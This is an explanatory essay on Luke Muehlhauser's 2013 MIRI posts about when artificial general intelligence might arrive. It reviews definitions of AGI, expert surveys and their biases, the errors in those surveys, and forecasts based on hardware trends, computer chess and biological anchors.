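# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 MIRI posts on when AI will be created

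## The question and how the 2013 posts framed it

"When Will AI Be Created?" is a blog post that Luke Muehlhauser published on 15 May 2013. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The "AI" in the title means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability across many kinds of task. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be confident that AGI is less than 30 years away, or that it is more than 100 years away, and he did not offer a date. That summer he wrote two companion posts on what "intelligence" and "AGI" should mean.

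Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, a name it kept until 2013. In a public question-and-answer session before the name change, Muehlhauser described it as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group." The mathematical research was on how to build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a very capable machine that stays safe and beneficial. Such work is useful only if AGI arrives within a certain window. If AGI is five years away, slow foundational research probably comes too late, and if it is a thousand years away, later generations can do the research better. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) gives MIRI's own target as AI-related events "at least a few decades away."

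That target raised a second worry about whether anyone can usefully prepare for something so distant. MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a researcher, to look at historical attempts. One of his cases was Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who worked out in the 1890s how carbon dioxide warms the planet. Sinick found the chemistry sound, but Arrhenius badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do good. Anyone who had burned more fuel because of his forecast would have done harm. MIRI drew no confident conclusions because it had looked at only a few cases, but this one shows that a forecaster can understand a mechanism and still be wrong about how fast it will act and whether its effects will be good.

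### A few decades or a few thousand years

MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* opens with a week in which human-level AI was in the news. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040. Writers at *The Economist* and *Forbes* seemed to hold much the same view, and Moshe Vardi, the editor of a widely read computer science magazine, also pointed to the 2040s. The research group AI Impacts says in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) that Drum got his date by extending the trend in computer hardware.

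Muehlhauser then turned to a 2009 video dialogue between Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. Yudkowsky was thinking in terms of decades, while Aaronson found a few thousand years more reasonable. Two weeks after the post, MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced a written version of the conversation produced by three volunteers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later published his own AI timelines.

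Two well-informed people therefore differed by a factor of perhaps a hundred. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the practical consequence in its summary of Muehlhauser's post: different time scales call for different policies. Aaronson, for example, had allowed in an earlier essay, *The Singularity Is Far*, that superintelligent machines might exist in a century, but he thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty, disease or climate change. In the comments under his post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he granted that Yudkowsky's preoccupation would be sensible for someone who believed that the singularity (the upheaval that superhuman AI would bring) was near and that actions taken now had a fighting chance of shaping it in predictable ways.

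After the post came out, Muehlhauser asked Aaronson whether he would still object that nobody knows how to act on AI risk if he shared the post's spread of probabilities over dates. Aaronson said no. If he gave significant weight to AI within a few decades, he wrote, "my views about the most pressing tasks today would almost certainly be different." Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) published the emails in *Can we know what to do about AI?*. Their apparent disagreement about what to do was therefore mostly about when AI would arrive, which is a good reason to think the question is worth answering, even if the answer is only a range.

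It is less clear what Aaronson's forecast actually was. Muehlhauser's email has him predicting that AI is probably several centuries away. Aaronson's own later account is that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", and that for all he knew the wait was thousands of years. These are different claims, and a little arithmetic shows how different. Suppose someone is so unsure that every factor of ten between 10 and 10,000 years seems equally likely. There are three such factors, so a third of the probability falls between 10 and 100 years. The share that falls within the first 30 years is

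(log₁₀ 30 − log₁₀ 10) / 3 ≈ 0.48 / 3 ≈ 16%.

A one-in-six chance of AGI within 30 years looks like "significant weight", and by Aaronson's own answer it should have changed his priorities. The limits of 10 and 10,000 years are arbitrary, and starting the range at 200 years would reduce that chance to zero. But the zero would come entirely from assuming that AGI cannot arrive within 200 years, a confident claim that needs its own defense.

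Aaronson later came to a similar view. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he wrote that he had thought he was being radically uncertain, but had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted its absence. He still defended part of his old position. He argued that no trend available in 2009 reliably pointed to a date, and that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a key insight, whereas progress came from making neural networks larger. Both the self-criticism and the defence seem right, since Yudkowsky was closer on the date but did not foresee how the progress would be made.

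Past predictions about technology have erred in both directions, so stories about them do not settle which side deserves the benefit of the doubt. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page accompanying a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites two predictions that were far too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright once despaired that powered flight was a thousand years away, and *The New York Times* predicted it would take a million years about two months before the Wrights flew. But the AI Impacts catalog lists predictions that were too optimistic. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good predicted human-level AI for 1993, give or take a decade, and in 2007 the entrepreneur Peter Voss predicted it in less than ten years.

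### What "AI" means in the posts

Some experts would not give a date because they rejected the term "human-level intelligence." MIRI's June 2013 post *What is Intelligence?* quotes several of them. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI society, called the question unanswerable because he did not accept the term as a meaningful notion. Alan Bundy, another AI scientist, thought the concept was not well formed.

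Muehlhauser replied that precision usually comes late in a field. Mathematicians used numbers for millennia before set theory properly defined them. His more recent example was the self-driving car, which engineers had worked toward for decades without agreeing whether the term covered a car that follows a buried cable, the 1995 Navlab car that steered itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States, or the robots that finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005.

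This works as a defense of doing research but is weaker as a defense of forecasting. In the same example, the self-driving car's arrival could be dated to 1995, to 2005, or to 2007, when cars completed an urban race in traffic. It could also be said not to have arrived by 2013, since Google's car still struggled with snow and difficult merges. The vague target did the engineers little harm, but it would have left even a skilled forecaster with an error of a decade or two.

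The working definition in the June post starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who had surveyed the existing definitions in 2007. They found that most converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser called this optimization power: how well an agent can steer the world toward what it prefers. He then added a correction for cost. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want, but one of them needs far more resources to do it, the thriftier one seems more intelligent. Hence:

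intelligence = optimization power / resources used.

Yudkowsky's phrase for the same idea was "efficient cross-domain optimization." The definition covers only a system's external performance, not whether it works by brute calculation or is conscious. Muehlhauser thought people mostly care about performance because it determines whether a machine can replace workers or improve itself without help.

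He admitted that the formula was still vague. He suggested making it precise by scoring agents on a standard set of goals and environments, weighted toward things that matter (science more than abstract painting, for example), with a penalty for resource use. Even then, the scale would have no threshold for "human-level", which a forecast needs.

### Four tests for AGI

MIRI's *What is AGI?*, from August 2013, tries to define AGI. Muehlhauser began with a hypothetical machine that should not count, a "Kludge AI" that a company makes by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It is superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. People are also terrible or mediocre at most tasks, so uneven ability does not rule the machine out. But it may lack the capacity to take on fairly arbitrary problems in unfamiliar settings and to apply what it learns in one domain to another. That capacity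 is hard to measure directly, so he listed four practical tests, in what he took to be increasing order of difficulty.

The easiest was a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Hugh Loebner had offered $100,000 since 1990 for a program that passed. The rules were not final, but Muehlhauser expected that a program would have to fool half the judges in a free 30-minute conversation while also interpreting sound and images. Nobody had yet won the smaller $25,000 prize.

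The next test was the coffee test, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues. A robot must enter an average American house it has never seen and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. The idea goes back to Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2007 that no one would ever build such a robot. Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

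Muehlhauser ranked the employment test hardest. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, had first suggested that human-level AI should be able to do the jobs people are paid for. He later required only the potential to automate those jobs, partly because many of them will vanish anyway. Muehlhauser proposed listing economically important occupations and setting a vocational exam for each. He conceded that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass every exam, but argued that an AGI, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, could train for each job much faster than a person.

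The choice among these tests can move a forecast by decades. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Elhefnawy 2010) describes a small survey that asked 21 attendees of a 2009 conference on AGI about four milestones. Fifteen expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, but a significant share answered "never" to some of the questions, especially the one about superhuman intelligence. Wording also matters, even when the milestone is nominally the same. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, later updated) reports that in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on how the question was worded.

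The tests also differ in kind, so a single ranking of their difficulty is doubtful. A forecast for the coffee test is largely a forecast about household robots. The employment test depends on which jobs count, what share of them a machine must be able to do, and at what cost compared with a human worker. Muehlhauser specified some of these in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, setting the bar at 95% of human occupations, with limits on cost and training. He noted that a different definition would have different implications. When Bergmann and Downie (2024) updated their explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, in July 2026, they still reported no academic consensus on what would qualify.

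Muehlhauser preferred Nilsson's employment test, but only tentatively, because earlier proposed tests had turned out to be poor signs of AGI. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. As late as 1976 Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Computers overtook the best human players about 15 years before the August post, yet AGI still seemed to Muehlhauser "several decades away." In the 1960s he might also have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but Google had got a long way by mapping almost every road in advance. A shortcut like that is much less likely to get a machine through exams for a hundred different occupations than through a single test. This seems the best argument for the employment test, although Muehlhauser did not spell it out.

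### The argument in outline

Much of the groundwork came from a 2012 book chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI could well follow, and that the outcome might be ruinous or enormously good depending on whether people kept control of the process. Timing was the first step in the chapter's argument about risk, and the 2013 post addresses only that step.

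According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Muehlhauser first set aside surveys of experts, because optimists may be more likely to end up in the sample and because research on forecasting suggests that experts answer this sort of question badly. He also thought that extending hardware trends would not settle the question, since AGI also needs software, and progress in software is uneven and hard to measure. Various events could also speed up or slow down progress. He was therefore left with wide uncertainty, which he expressed through the bounds of 30 and 100 years. He thought forecasters could still make quantitative predictions, combine many people's estimates, break the problem into smaller parts, and name in advance the signposts that would show which future was unfolding.

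## Evidence from expert opinion

Muehlhauser doubted both the samples and the experts' judgement in surveys that ask people who work on AI when AGI will arrive.

The samples suffer from selection bias, meaning that the people who answer differ systematically from the group one wants to know about. A table of surveys in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* shows how much this can matter. In a poll at the 2009 conference on AGI, the median respondent thought AGI was as likely as not to exist by 2040. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting marking half a century of AI research, 82% of those polled said human-level AI would take more than 50 years or would never come. Both polls were small, and Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and wrote the reading group's guide, guessed that many of the AI@50 respondents were not AI experts.

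The doubt about experts' judgement rests on research into expertise described in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Experts do well on tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts and, above all, give quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody can practise predicting the arrival of AGI, because it will happen only once. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the conditions for good expert performance clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that everyone expects them to make some errors.

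They also distinguished "grind", which needs only labour and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have the idea that solves a famous problem. Many people had predicted AI from the growth of computing power alone, treating AGI as grind without showing that it needed no new ideas.

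### Michie's poll of 1972

Muehlhauser made an exception for one old survey. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their estimates of the time until a computer showed adult human-level intelligence were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. About half of those who answered another question thought the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs was negligible, and most of the rest thought it was substantial.

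The respondents to this poll came from the field at large, not from a gathering of AGI enthusiasts, so the sample is less obviously biased than the later ones. It may still not be representative, because Michie did not explain how the respondents were chosen or how many people declined to answer. It is also unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting progress and could only "record samples of subjective opinion."

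Michie reports 67 respondents, but Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives 63 without explaining the difference. Michie's figure is the better one for the poll as a whole. Four people may have skipped the question about human-level intelligence, but this is a guess.

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace noted that this was a longer wait than the 30 to 40 years that respondents gave in almost all later surveys. When she wrote, in January 2015, almost three quarters of the 1972 predictions could still come true. No machine could do every human job in 2022, so the people who answered "50" were wrong if their answer is read literally. However, they seem to have had only five options, and Grace suggested that someone who expected a wait of 35 years might have rounded up to 50. By the same logic, someone who expected 60 would have rounded down. If AGI arrives by the mid-2030s,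 the computer scientists' median answer in 1972 will have been off by little more than a decade.

That would be a good forecast, but it is weak evidence of skill, because the answers were so spread out that some were likely to be close. "More than 50 years" has already proved correct, but it would have been just as correct if AGI took a thousand years.

### The twenty-year cluster and a spreadsheet error

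Much of the 2013 scepticism about experts came from Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of public predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for MIRI and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, but many clustered about 20 years after the predictions were made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) that they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove the researcher wrong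 in mid-career.

They also tested a rival theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It did poorly, with only 12 of 55 predictions falling within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Muehlhauser's argument depended most on the finding that experts' and non-experts' predictions looked alike, since there is little point in surveying experts if expertise adds nothing. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result almost certainly came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public dataset had no column for whether a predictor was an expert, but it had one for how the predictor had arrived at the date. One of the eight possible entries in that column was "expert authority", which Grace inferred meant either an expert relying on intuition or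 a non-expert relying on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, and 33 did not.

An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, whose definition of intelligence Muehlhauser had borrowed, was classed as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good appeared in both groups. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. That was enough to make the comparison uninformative.

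Armstrong then sorted the predictors by what they actually worked on, and Grace published his new figures with her post. The table below compares his figures with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65 predictions.

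| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years (Armstrong) | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years (Armstrong) | Median date in statements since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, and their median date was 18 years earlier. But the medians come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups.

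The correction weakens Muehlhauser's case in one respect and supports it in another. It removes the evidence that experts predict no differently from anyone else, but it also shows that the people most committed to AGI give much earlier dates than their colleagues, as one would expect if his worry about selection bias was right. It does not show which group is right. Optimists may choose to work on AGI, or people who work on it may see promise that others miss.

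The cluster itself survives in a weaker form. Armstrong still found that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. People often take this to mean that AI has always been 20 years off, but the data are a poor test of that. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions, but most of them came within 20 years of one another, so there was little time for opinion to change. The six earliest predictions do differ from the rest. All six gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of getting six out of six is

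(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

Neither the argument about feedback nor the disagreement among predictors depends on the spreadsheet. If one person predicts 2030 and another predicts 2080, at least one of them must be far off, whatever their credentials.

### How large the selection bias is

In the 2014 comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace disagreed with Muehlhauser's view that selection bias makes surveys nearly useless. She thought the bias was probably no more than a few decades, that researchers could roughly measure it, and that its direction was known. If enthusiasts give dates that are too early, their answers can serve as a lower bound on the date. For example, if AI experts say there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2022, the real chance is probably no higher than that.

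She estimated the size by comparing groups. AGI researchers should be among the most optimistic people about AGI, yet their median prediction was only a couple of decades earlier than other AI researchers'. She expected the difference between AI researchers and other informed people to be no larger.

AI Impacts found further support by comparing surveys with public statements. People who volunteer a prediction probably have something exciting to say, whereas survey respondents are only answering a question. If this affects the dates they give, surveys should produce later dates, and they mostly did. AI researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for similar public statements. Respondents at the 2009 AGI conference gave 2040, compared with 2033. The largest difference was 23 years, and about half the comparisons showed little or no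 difference. AI Impacts put the typical difference at around a decade. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the dataset records a public statement that AI will exist by 2060 as a prediction of 2060, even if the speaker privately expects it by 2045.

Grace seems right that a bias of roughly known size is a reason to adjust a survey rather than discard it. The claim about the bias's direction is less secure. Nils Nilsson thought that the field's early embarrassments had made AI researchers careful to stay respectable, which would make their predicted dates later. Comparing groups would also miss any mistake shared by everyone in and around AI.

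### Larger surveys and the effect of wording

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to survey more than just enthusiasts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, they invited 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 111 attendees of two AGI conferences, 250 members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

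The combined medians were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. But the AGI attendees were much more likely to reply than the rest, making up 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who answered (72 of 170). Their median for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors, and this ten-year difference fits Grace's estimate of the bias. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, thought that only the most cited group avoided the sampling problems of earlier surveys, although just 29 of its 100 members had replied.

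Other senior researchers sounded more cautious. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 80 fellows of the main American AI society who responded, 67.5% thought that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Superintelligence is a harder milestone than HLMI, and the result is compatible with a median of 2050.

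Grace and her colleagues then began a series of much larger surveys, which got 352 replies in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. They invited researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, whether or not those researchers had shown an interest in AGI. This largely deals with the complaint that surveyors only ask enthusiasts, although people still choose whether to reply.

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as existing when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey (first published as 2059). In the 2023 survey it fell by 13 years, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out between the last two surveys. The drop suggests that the earlier medians rested on little firm knowledge, though a single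 large revision after surprising news is not irrational. The 2023 answers are now three years old.

A larger problem is that the answers still depended on wording, as they had in 2016. The researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the 2023 median was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations. This is very strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier.

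Nobody knows exactly why the answers differ by 69 years. Respondents to the occupations question first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably makes full automation seem further away. Respondents to the tasks question were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which would make the date somewhat earlier. One attempt to combine the two sets of answers gives a median of 2073, but we cannot learn from an average of inconsistent answers which one the researchers would keep if someone pointed out the conflict.

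Robin Hanson, an economist, got a still longer wait by asking about the past. He asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Answers of 5% or 10% were typical, and few respondents thought progress was accelerating. At 10% every 20 years, the whole journey takes

20 / 0.10 = 200 years.

These differences are much larger than the "few decades" that Grace attributed to selection bias, so the selection bias Muehlhauser criticized in the surveys was the smaller problem. Surveyors can reach a broader sample of researchers, as Grace's team did, and still get answers two generations apart depending on how they phrase the question.

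### How the experts did on nearer dates

Researchers in the 2016 survey also predicted narrower achievements, some only a few years off, and these predictions provide some of the feedback that AGI forecasts lack. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the results in 2023. The experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late, so they were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

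This is a much better record than the research on expertise would suggest. But many of these milestones extended work the respondents already knew, and a good record over seven years does not guarantee a good record over 40 years.

Perhaps the right experts are people who are good at forecasting. Grace suggested something like this in 2014, when she compared AI researchers to bakers, who can be excellent at baking cakes without being good at predicting the future of the cake industry. A 2022 tournament included both AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The organisers could not wait decades to score the long-range answers, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, while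 the nine AI specialists gave 2046.

So far the superforecasters have been too cautious. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI systems did so in July of that year. One miss proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but it is a reason to doubt that general forecasting skill can replace knowledge of the field.

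### How optimistic the early researchers were

In 2016, Muehlhauser looked into the history behind a common argument for ignoring AI experts, which is that they have been promising human-level AI since the 1950s. His findings are in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). He concluded that hype about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much of it there was. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointments. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were narrow programs with commercial uses.

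Michie's poll supports this account. It was taken near the end of the most excited period, and most respondents still expected to wait 50 years or more. It also covers far more people than the famous quotations. Grace counted only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI dataset, and those were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts he had graphed came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed. Members of a close-knit circle read and persuade one another, so their forecasts are not independent, and a cluster of similar dates may reflect one shared opinion. He was unsure what he would have made of the early optimism at the time, because he could not tell whether its critics would have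 persuaded him or whether he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions himself.

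## Evidence from trends, and what could break them

Trend extrapolation has an advantage over asking experts because anyone can check the data and redo the calculation. AI forecasters have most often used the falling price of computing. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* describes the usual method, which is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and then work out when a computer that powerful will be affordable.

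The estimate for the brain is shaky. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how much hardware a computer would need to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain. But nobody knows how much of the brain's activity is computation. In a deliberately implausible example from AI Impacts, some neurons fire only to keep themselves ready for use, so counting all the firing would overestimate the computation.

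Even an exact figure would not have satisfied Muehlhauser, because a powerful computer still needs a program. His later review for Open Philanthropy gives the honeybee as an example. Computers had probably matched the power of a bee's brain for some time, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could survive on its own in the wild, find its own energy and help build a home.

Software trends are difficult to extrapolate because progress is uneven and hard to measure. Engineers can compare two computers by operations per second per dollar, but they have no such unit for comparing progress in translation software with progress in planning software. Hardware and software can also substitute for each other, as when a fast machine makes up for a crude algorithm. Cheaper computing therefore makes the programmers' job easier, but it does not produce AGI by itself.

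### Computer chess

Muehlhauser thought a trend would be useful for forecasting AGI if it was regular enough to extrapolate and if reaching some level on it would imply that AGI had arrived.

Computer chess was Muehlhauser's example of regular progress. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, programs have improved fairly steadily since 1951, when Alan Turing published the first one that could play a full game. Chess programs search through possible continuations, and each time their speed multiplies by the same factor, their ratings rise by roughly the same number of points. In a 1993 online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley 1993), one contributor estimated that looking one move further ahead added about 200 rating points and required more than four times the speed. Moravec (1998) gave special credit to a ten-millionfold increase in the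 number of move sequences that machines could explore, although programmers also needed a handful of good ideas.

In 1986 David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, extrapolated from the ratings that programs had achieved between 1967 and 1985. The trend reached world champion level in 1994. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship estimated when a program would reach that level, and their mean answer was 2005. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the extrapolation was three years early and the experts' mean was eight years late.

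The extrapolation beat the experts' mean but only tied with their median. Jay Whitley, who posted the figures, put the median at about 2000, which is three years out, as the extrapolation was. The mean is a poor summary of what the experts thought, because it leaves out anyone who answered "never" and a few distant dates can pull it far from the typical answer.

Among the individual answers, Levy's was 2014, so he did not trust his own graph. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later led the design of Deep Blue, said 1994. Robert Hyatt, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, said 2000, but by 1993 he had changed this to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years puzzling over isolated passed pawns, which win some games and lose others. His program could not search far enough ahead to tell which, and he thought Kasparov would exploit such gaps in its knowledge. The difficulty was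 real, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later. An expert who knows a particular obstacle well may give it too much weight, much as survey respondents gave later dates after thinking about surgeons and truck drivers.

It is also uncertain whether 1997 is the right date to score forecasts against. Levy (1997) concluded after the match that Deep Blue was clearly among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. If the milestone is a computer that is clearly better than every human, it came somewhat later, and the experts' forecasts look better. Chess is therefore good evidence that software progress can be regular, but weak evidence that extrapolating trends gives better forecasts than experts do.

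It also fails the other condition, because beating Kasparov brought Deep Blue no closer to AGI. On Moravec's scale, the machine had about 3% of a brain's processing power, all of it specialized for chess.

### MIRI's data and the 2015 review

Later in 2013, MIRI tried to supply some of the missing data on software by publishing Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which covered areas such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. On those figures, a forecast based on hardware alone would leave out between a third and a half of the total improvement. The data were noisy, but most of the gains were small and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. This counts against the idea that software progress is too uneven to extrapolate. But Grace could only study areas with a usable measure, and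 progress may be smoother there than elsewhere.

In 2014, Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber published a post on which trends in information technology were exponential. Muehlhauser (2015) still knew of few analyses of software trends, but named Grace's study as one.

A later experiment suggests that the share of progress due to software depends on the standard of performance chosen. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commissioned tests of old and new chess programs and described the results in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021). With modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the computing that the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware seems much more important by that standard. But software seems more important for playing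 at the standard of 2015, because the old programs cannot reach it on any realistic amount of hardware. Anyone extrapolating software progress therefore has to choose a standard first.

Muehlhauser's 2015 review cited a 2012 study by Mullins, the most exhaustive review of past technology forecasts he had seen, which suggested that quantitative trend analysis was usually more accurate than expert judgement or any other method. But when he revised the review in April 2016, he was inclined to give "very little weight" to forecasts based on the brain. Most of these implied that brain-level hardware would cost $1 million at some point between a few years before 2015 and about 2055. Some forecasters had added years for the difficulty of software, but every such allowance he had seen seemed to be based on intuition.

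The dates extrapolated from hardware trends agreed quite well with expert surveys. But Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had publicized their extrapolations for years, and many experts may have based their own dates on these extrapolations. If so, the surveys are not independent evidence.

Muehlhauser's own 70% confidence interval for the wait until high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years. He added that if he forgot this answer and was asked again, he might just as easily say 15 to 90 or 10 to 150. He was more confident that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years, and he was right. He based that judgement partly on a list of things AI could not yet do, such as beat people at every Atari 2600 game, and he admitted that turning such a list into a number of years was also guesswork.

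### Biological anchors

Earlier forecasters had asked when a computer would match a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI capable enough to transform the economy. She used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. A low anchor was the computation a brain does while a child grows up, and the highest was an estimate of the computation evolution needed to produce human brains. She gave most weight to the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly brain size. She then projected hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford each amount. Her median was about 2050.

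This improved on the older method because it treated better software as a steady fall in the amount of computation required. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that such a forecast still depends on how much computing AGI would take at each level of knowledge about building AI, and he wrote that we know almost nothing about that amount. The forecast also depends on how much computing will be available and how fast that knowledge will grow, and only the supply of computing has a steady graph. He compared the method to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

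He also argued that the method had a record of failure. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, summarizes the case against Moravec, who in 1988 supposedly predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2008 computers reached the power he had projected for 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Christiano thought this misread Moravec, who had written that the hardware for a humanlike computer would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Christiano took his forecast for AI to be somewhere between those dates. Another commenter pointed out that Moravec's 1988 book put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. On either reading the forecast has not yet failed, so it is poor evidence that the method never works.

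Carl Shulman, another researcher, defended the emphasis on computing. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI and the number of researchers by only a few, so growth in computing probably explained more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied that a steady number of researchers can still produce a steady stream of new algorithms. She asked whether any amount of computing would let a 1960s chatbot like Eliza compete with GPT-3.

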